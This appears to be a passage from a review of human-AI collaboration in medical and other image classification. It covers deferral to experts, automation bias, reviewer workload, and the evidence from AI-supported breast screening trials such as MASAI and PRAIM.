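Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding experts on ImageNet, using simulated experts on dog breeds, each specialising in five different breeds. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%. With real annotators, going from 2 to 8 raised it from 15.2% to 16.7% on one image collection and from 1.3% to 3.4% on another.

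Their remedy, PiCCE, considers only the experts who answered a training image correctly and rewards deferral to the one with the highest current score. With PiCCE, the outputs for the two classes in the example would stay at or above 0.40 and 0.10, however many experts there are. On ImageNet, it lowered the error rate with 20 experts to 41.3%. But on the second collection with real annotators, one version's error rate still rose from 1.2% to 2.0% as experts were added. A two-stage system avoids damaging the classifier because its predictor is fixed, but its router still has to learn whose answers to use.

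### Differences between groups of people

Deferral can also treat groups less equally than either the model or the human would alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested a network that flags offensive tweets and measured the gap in false-positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the network and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for a system that deferred by comparing the network's confidence with the expert's.

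*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) addresses such gaps with PecMan, a system that has a separate classifier for each patient group, such as men and women. A router can send a case to one or more of these classifiers, a clinician, or both, without needing the patient's group as an input. On four medical image collections, PecMan was more accurate than the systems it was compared with and performed more equally across groups.

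The clinicians were simulated, however, and on three of the four collections they made random errors at the same rate on every image. A router therefore can't learn which images these clinicians judge better. If it can only accept the network's prediction or defer to one of them, a well-calibrated confidence threshold is already the best rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians' errors may depend on the difficulty of the case and the patient's group.

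### Deferring part of an image

A network that outlines an organ or tumour predicts a label for every pixel, and it may be wrong only along one blurred edge. In *DeferredSeg*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a router that sends some pixels to an expert and accepts the network's answer for the rest. An extra loss term encourages the router to choose connected regions, which a person could correct more easily than scattered pixels.

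The results are Dice scores. A Dice score is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 100%.

| Task | Expert | Network alone | With deferral | Pixels deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumour | Simulated | 59.2% | 91.0% | 0.48% |
| Kidney | Clinician | 90.7% | 94.5% | 3.22% |
| Brain growth | Clinician | 83.2% | 86.7% | 1.27% |
| Parts of the retina | Clinician | 96.8% | 97.4% | 1.98% |

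The gains were much smaller with real clinicians. Even these gains may be overstated for the kidney and retina, because the reference outline was a consensus that included the same clinician's work. For brain growth, the reference came from other people.

Tian and colleagues also compared their router with a method that sends the expert the patches where the network is least certain. Both methods used the same expert and about the same share of pixels. The patch method reached only 65.4% on liver tumours and 91.3% on kidneys. Part of this difference may arise because patches are coarser than pixels.

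Correcting a small share of an image's pixels may still take considerable work. In an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, 0.48% is about 5,000 pixels, and a tumour may occupy only a small part of the scan too. The clinicians had outlined the structures in advance, without seeing which regions the router would choose, and Tian and colleagues did not measure how long it would take to correct only those regions.

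Adding an expert can make the result worse. In tests on prostate scans, the Dice score was 95.2% with one simulated expert, 94.1% with two and 96.9% with five. The two experts' strengths may have been too similar for the router to choose reliably between them.

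## How reliable is the person who is asked?

Tests of deferral that use simulated experts or past readings assume that people judge escalated images as well as any others. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The system escalated the roughly 1% of photographs whose scores fell in a range where the networks tended to be less accurate than people. The experiment used 80 of these, half of which the networks had misclassified.

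Volunteers who labelled the wider collection were individually right about 96% of the time. On the escalated photographs, participants who knew nothing about the networks' output were right only 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The volunteers were different people, so experience may explain part of the gap. But the participants also did worse on the photographs that the networks had misclassified. Without seeing the prediction, they were right on 50.5% of these and 66.3% of the others.

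The networks were right 57.7% of the time across all the escalated photographs in the test collection. If the participants had kept the same two rates on these photographs, they would have been right about 60% of the time, so escalation would have gained only about two percentage points.

Under the cost rule, a less reliable reviewer raises the threshold for escalation. With an error cost of 100, a review cost of 2 and a reviewer who is wrong on 41.6% of escalated images, escalation is worthwhile only when the network's error probability exceeds 43.6%. A hospital that used the reviewer's error rate on ordinary images, say 4%, would set the threshold at 6% and request many reviews that don't help.

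### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured it in 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

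| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap is the benefit of a correct suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and did not test a working product.

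*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% (ten cancers) when reading alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI. Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

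False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. In one of these cases, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI and only two with it. The AI's marks on that case had scores of 35 or lower out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. If this pattern holds generally, a missing warning does more harm than a false one. Radiologists asked to glance over X-rays that a hospital's system has already filed as "normal" would then probably find fewer of the silent errors than they would have found unaided.

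Experience helps readers resist wrong AI suggestions, but the studies disagree on how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which had a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false findings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, even the very experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Both studies had too few readers to establish how much protection experience gives.

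All three experiments mainly tested cases where the AI was wrong. The AI's effect can be positive when its outputs are a mix of right and wrong. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared 12 radiologists' readings of screening mammograms with and without an AI system. According to Hall (2025), the area under the ROC curve was 4% higher with the AI, and the radiologists looked longer at the regions with lesions. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ.

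Reliance on the AI can also change over months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully, and the rejection rate alone does not show which. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a coarse measure of whether radiologists missed more clots.

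### Advice from an uncertain network

An escalated prediction usually has low confidence, so the effect of uncertain advice matters most here. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. A panel of five chest specialists set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

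The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and made results worse when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, moved the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's diagnosis.

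Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight and treating it as independent of their own. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose half of all patients have a disease. A radiologist estimates a 70% probability from a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI also gives 70%. If the two estimates rested on separate evidence, the odds would multiply (7/3 × 7/3) and the combined probability would be 84%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its answer adds no information and the estimate should stay at 70%.

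According to one radiology study, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This supports escalation as a way of dividing the work, but it is also a reason not to show the reviewer the doubtful prediction.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, they combined 106 experiments from many fields, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

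The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. A monitor would create the more favourable condition if it escalated only the cases that people judge better than the AI, but the wildlife experiment shows that a low confidence score doesn't guarantee that they will.

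In over 95% of the systems in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's earlier analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Few experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers covered 420 papers on generative AI, a different technology from image classifiers. They again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Experiments that divided the work between them had better results, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks.

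### Rare targets and long watches

People miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

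Escalation can reduce this effect by making errors less rare for the reviewer. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the network was wrong on 5% of all images but on 27% of the escalated ones. Someone checking the accepted predictions would find an error in only about one image in 85. If people miss rare network errors the way they missed the hidden tools, that person would probably miss a substantial share of them. Escalation doesn't help with rarity when nearly every alert is false, as when a camera operator sees one real gun in 500 alerts.

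The effect also makes it hard to apply reader studies to daily practice. In the study by Taib and colleagues, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to examine how high prevalence affects radiologists. In ordinary screening, nearly all the women are healthy, so readers may miss a larger share of cancers than in these studies.

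Attention also declines during a long watch. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was far duller than most real work, but it resembles supervising a stream of mostly correct predictions. A reviewer who gets individual requests doesn't have to notice the problem unprompted, but this helps less if requests are so rare that the reviewer's attention has wandered when one arrives, as when a driver has stopped watching the road.

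### What to show the reviewer

A request for help can show the network's prediction, hide it, or reveal it after the reviewer has answered. Bondi and colleagues tested the first two options and also varied whether participants knew that the system had escalated the photograph. Knowing this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, perhaps because people looked harder at an image they expected to be difficult. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when participants knew about the escalation but did not see the prediction.

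The harm came from photographs that the networks had misclassified. Participants who saw only the wrong prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Seeing a correct prediction helped less than seeing a wrong one hurt, because people tended to give the correct answer anyway. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew about the escalation, though their results differed from the other participants' in other ways.

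Hiding the prediction had a drawback in a hospital setting. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases, including chest X-rays, of patients with breathing failure who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld), and showed the message "the model defers to you". This monitor was far better than most real ones.

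The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | Treatment correct | Needless treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought needless treatment back to about the level of clinicians working alone. But out of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without any AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone had confirmed that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen for other conditions may also have drawn their attention. Each photograph in the wildlife experiment had only one question, so no partial answer could distract people.

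In an exploratory comparison, missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

Revealing the prediction later is a compromise. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiologists the AI's output at the start of a reading with showing it after they had recorded a provisional answer. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so delaying the prediction makes most sense when predictions are often wrong, as escalated ones are.

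The request could also give a reason, such as "blurred image" or "unlike the training images". Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues told people only that the system had deferred, so their results do not show whether a specific reason would work better. Findings on explanations of the prediction itself are mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or displayed confidence. *AutoAnalysis*, also by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a mammography study in which one form of explanation, heatmaps that colour the areas that influenced the AI, could make a wrong output more persuasive.

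None of these experiments directly compares a narrow yes-or-no question with a view of the whole case. A narrow question is quicker to answer, but it leaves out anything the system did not flag. Clinical history helped participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which is indirect evidence for showing reviewers more of the case. If the reviewer sees only the pixels that the network has already processed, the main advantage of asking a person may be lost.

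### How many reviewers are needed

Suppose a system sends 120 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to review. That is 240 minutes of work per hour, enough to fill the time of four reviewers. But four are too few, because requests arrive irregularly. Reviewers are sometimes idle and can't make up that time when several requests arrive together, so the queue keeps growing over time.

If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives the average wait:

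$$W = \frac{C}{n/s - \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of requests per minute, $s$ the average review time in minutes, $n$ the number of reviewers and $C$ the probability that all of them are busy when a request arrives. For five reviewers $C$ is 0.55, so the average wait is 0.55/(2.5 − 2), or 1.1 minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | Grows without limit |
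| 5 | 80% | 66 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 17 seconds |
| 7 | 57% | 5 seconds |

Five reviewers are more than enough for X-rays that can wait until the afternoon. For a possible gun on camera, even a 17-second wait may be too long, so the operator needs more colleagues, even though they will be idle much of the time.

Two minutes may also be too low an estimate. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took an average of 167 seconds per patient, with a standard deviation of 156 seconds. At that speed, six reviewers would be busy 93% of the time, and the average wait would be about five minutes. Showing reviewers more information can add to their workload. AuntMinnie reports that reading times rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no AI marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, though the heavily marked cases may also have been harder.

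A surge in requests can create a backlog that lasts for hours. Suppose five reviewers can handle 150 requests an hour and normally receive 120. If a new scanner doubles the rate to 240, 90 requests are waiting after one hour, and the next one to arrive waits 36 minutes. Even if the rate immediately returns to 120, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 30 requests an hour and need three hours to clear it. Surges are likely because one cause, such as fog, a software fault or a power failure, can affect many cameras at once. Adding reviewers for the average day therefore doesn't prevent backlogs, and the system also needs a safe action for requests that no one answers in time.

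### Does review add safety or move the blame?

The safety argument for escalation is strongest when the reviewer has information the network lacks or is better at the task. Clinical history improved radiologists' diagnoses, and combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI. Escalation also makes human review practical by reducing the time it takes. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would reduce a month's review of wildlife photographs from 302 hours to about three.

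Critics argue that a human reviewer can serve mainly as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Its evidence includes the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. These cases show how people assign responsibility after an accident, but they do not measure whether the human made the system less safe.

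The experiments make the criticism more plausible by showing that the system influences the reviewer's mistakes. A clinician who wrongly leaves a patient untreated after reading "the model defers to you" has formally decided alone, but the message made the mistake more likely. The reviewer may also contribute little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists accepted nearly every clot the AI flagged, while others rejected half. Near-constant agreement may be justified if the AI is almost always right, but then the review changes very little.

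An organisation can check how reliable its reviewers are by counting how often they change the outcome and how often the change is correct. Suppose they review 1,000 escalated predictions and change 30, correcting 20 errors and introducing 10, for a net reduction of ten errors. If an error costs 100 units and a review costs 2, the reviews cost 2,000 units and save 1,000. The reviewers also become responsible for all 1,000 decisions.

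## How does escalation work in medical imaging, and what have trials found?

Breast screening has provided the largest tests of AI and radiologists working together on real patients. Screening programmes take breast X-rays, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each woman's images, and if they suspect cancer, they recall her for further tests. Most of the women are healthy, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images, and many countries have too few radiologists for the work.

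### Four ways to use the AI's score

The AI gives each scan a score for how likely it is to show disease. Hospitals can use that score in several ways, which differ mainly in who still reads the low-scoring scans.

| Design | What a high or low score changes | Who reads a low-scoring scan |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the number of readers | A high score adds a second radiologist | One radiologist |
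| Warning after a "normal" reading | A high score triggers another look | The usual one or two radiologists |
| Reordering the queue | A high score moves the scan forward | The usual radiologist, but later |
| Clearing scans automatically | A low score produces a "normal" report | No one |

Only automatic clearing produces accepted predictions in the sense used so far. In the other designs, a radiologist reads every scan, so a cancer the AI misses goes undetected only if the radiologist misses it too.

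Reordering scans changes how long patients wait but not how many scans radiologists read. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024) treats reordering as a separate strategy from removing normal X-rays. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting and each takes two minutes to read. If the 80th shows a collapsed lung, it waits 158 minutes. If the software flags it and nine others and moves them to the front, it waits at most 18 minutes. But if the software overlooks a collapsed lung on the 30th X-ray, up to ten flagged X-rays may move ahead of it, adding up to 20 minutes to its wait.

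A high score can also lead to a step other than a second reading. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), mammograms above a set score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024), invited women whose mammograms looked normal to the radiologists but had AI scores in the top 6.9%. Among the women who agreed to take part, researchers randomly chose who would have an MRI scan.

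### Disease risk and uncertainty

A disease-risk score estimates how likely the patient is to have the disease, whereas the monitors described earlier estimate how likely the network is to be wrong. Three invented mammograms show the difference for a well-calibrated network that predicts cancer when it puts the probability of cancer above 50%.

| Mammogram | Probability of cancer | Prediction | Probability of error |
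|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | No cancer | 0.1% |
| B | 40% | No cancer | 40% |
| C | 95% | Cancer | 5% |

Triage by risk puts C first, while triage by uncertainty puts B first. In screening, the two methods would rank most mammograms in the same order, because very few have a cancer probability above 50%. Below 50%, the probability of cancer is also the probability that a "no cancer" prediction is wrong.

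The difference matters more when the network meets an image unlike those it was trained on. It may give a low risk score to a mammogram from an unfamiliar machine, and triage by risk then gives that image less human attention. A monitor for unfamiliar images might have escalated it. In the three large mammography studies below, extra attention depended on how suspicious the AI rated the scan. CoDoC and the 2026 chest X-ray deferral study did compare the AI's reliability with the clinician's, but only on past readings.

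### MASAI: one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

In the AI group described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial CNN-based system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. The scores were calibrated so that each covered about a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

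This is triage by disease risk, and a score of 10 does not mean that cancer is likely. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), which used Norwegian screening data, version 1.7 of an AI model gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same share applied in MASAI, which used Transpara 1.7, about one woman in 18 with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening found.

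The software failed to process 342 mammograms, which then received standard reading. This fallback covered only technical failures. If the software processed an unusual image and gave it a low score, a single radiologist read it.

For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only after reading the images themselves. But they could see the overall score from the start, so automation bias could still affect how they read a mammogram with a low score, such as 2.

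The table combines these results with the final ones from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
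| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are screening's closest equivalent to silent errors, although some develop only after the mammogram. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall.

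The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the standard group, and screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The extra detections more likely came from the AI's scores, its marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest cases than from triage alone, which gave most women one reader instead of the standard two. A hospital that adopted only triage might therefore reduce the number of readings without finding more cancers.

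### What the "12% cut" means

MASAI's main purpose was to check that AI-supported screening didn't lead to many more interval cancers, so it used a non-inferiority test with a margin of 20%, set in advance. AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with standard screening.

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the method passed. The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because it is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

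News coverage often treated the 12% reduction as an established effect, as in AusDoc's headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". The Lancet's press release, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), says AI-supported screening reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers, which is correct as a count, but the difference was only 11 cancers, or one for every 4,700 women. If AI had no effect, about 41% of such trials would still show a difference at least this large.

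The coverage also stressed that the AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these subgroup figures as descriptive. A rough calculation gives a ratio of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain this difference too.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the gain came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

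### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

The German PRAIM study tested a different design in 461,818 women at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software from Vara that uses CNNs to score each mammogram from 0 to 1. The software tagged about the least suspicious 57% as "normal", selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net", and gave no recommendation on the rest.

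Of the three studies, PRAIM comes closest to triage by uncertainty, because its software left a scan untagged when the score was neither very low nor very high. But the scores measured suspicion of cancer rather than uncertainty, and untagged scans did not get an additional reader. Two radiologists read every mammogram, including those tagged "normal".

The safety net applied after a radiologist had called a mammogram unsuspicious. If the AI's score was high enough, an alert showed the suspicious area and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077, recalled 541 and found cancer in 204.

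About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about six cancers per 1,000 women in the whole study. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have found some of them. The planned follow-up of two to three years should help show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so these figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment that a randomised trial would not have needed. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the standard group. Before adjustment,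 the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. To adjust, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to mammograms that had a similar chance of being read either way. When they replaced the AI with a placebo as a check, they found almost no difference between the groups, as expected if the adjustment worked.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those selected for the safety net. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI group.

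Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no one had read the "normal" mammograms. Reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the standard group. However, the calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it omits any that the software tagged "normal" and both readers missed.

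The tag itself may also have made such misses more common. In the standard group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had rated "normal", or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 1.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small and radiologists' choice of software could explain the gap, but we would also expect a gap like this if the tag led radiologists to look less carefully.

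### The US study: a specialist for disagreements

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI can't save work by removing a second reader. In *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that adds a second reader for selected scans. They compared 370,692 examinations done before the system was introduced with 208,891 done afterwards, at 109 sites in four states.

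The software, made by DeepHealth, showed the radiologist a level of suspicion and boxes around suspicious areas. If the software's score was above a set threshold but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast-imaging specialist reviewed the scan. If the specialist agreed with the AI, the specialist discussed the scan with the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

Scans went to specialist review when the AI rated the disease risk as high and the radiologist disagreed. A recall despite a low AI score did not lead to specialist review. The first radiologist read every scan, so low-scoring scans still had one human reader. Specialists reviewed 16,763 scans, or 8% of the total.

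| | Before | With AI and specialist review |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Recalls per 100 examinations | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 4.4 | 5.0 |

There were about six additional recalls for each additional cancer found. The AI period yielded roughly 207 additional cancers, so even if specialist review found all of them, each took about 81 reviews. The true number of reviews per additional cancer is probably higher, because the first radiologist also saw the AI's marks. Louis and colleagues could not separate the effects of the marks from those of the review.

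A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may have changed between the two periods. Louis and colleagues adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, breast density and the individual radiologist, and still found an increase of 1.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations. They had too little follow-up to report interval cancers or sensitivity. All of them were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth, and neither the data nor the code is open to outside researchers.

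### Do the extra cancers matter?

Screening can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm and exposing women to treatment they did not need. A higher detection rate can't rule this out. In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other additional cancers might have surfaced in later screening rounds or never, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

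Much of the concern is about in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. AI-supported screening found 68 of these in MASAI, compared with 45 in the standard group. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* notes that in situ interval cancers did not fall as a result. Hernström and colleagues reply that about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more likely to progress, and that the lowest grade did not increase. Most of the additional cancers overall were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, takes this as a sign of real benefit, although it calls the fall in interval cancers nonsignificant.

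In PRAIM, in situ cancers made up more than half of the increase in detected cancers. Detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women for in situ cancers and from 4.8 to 5.2 for invasive ones, though the invasive increase could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that some of the in situ cancers would have become invasive and appeared later, but they accept that only follow-up can show how many.

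### One system, few sites and missing ethnicity data

Gommers and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that MASAI tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, and that their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. According to ScienceBlog, the four sites also shared a single reading centre. In the press release, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, calls for cautious introduction with continuous monitoring. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

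A new version of the same software can change who gets a second reader. In the Norwegian comparison, the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% with version 1.7 to 93.5% with version 2.1, while the share of interval cancers with that score was about 45% under both versions.

A threshold chosen on past images may also be wrong for current ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from the British health service, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live images differed enough from the past ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. In a system like MASAI's, a similar shift could send too many women's scans to two readers or, more dangerously, too few.

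MASAI collected no data on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that this prevents any analysis of how the AI performs in diverse populations. The US study provides some of this data, though for a different product. Detection rose by 20.4% among Black women and by 21.8% among both Hispanic and white women. Recalls rose most among Hispanic women, from 10.8 to 11.8 per 100. The British study found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but neither study shows that Transpara works equally well for all groups.

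### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Automatic clearing has gone furthest with chest X-rays, which are common and often normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) cites studies in which 1% to 20% showed disease. In the United Kingdom, about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Oxipit's product was the first to get European certification to report normal chest X-rays autonomously.

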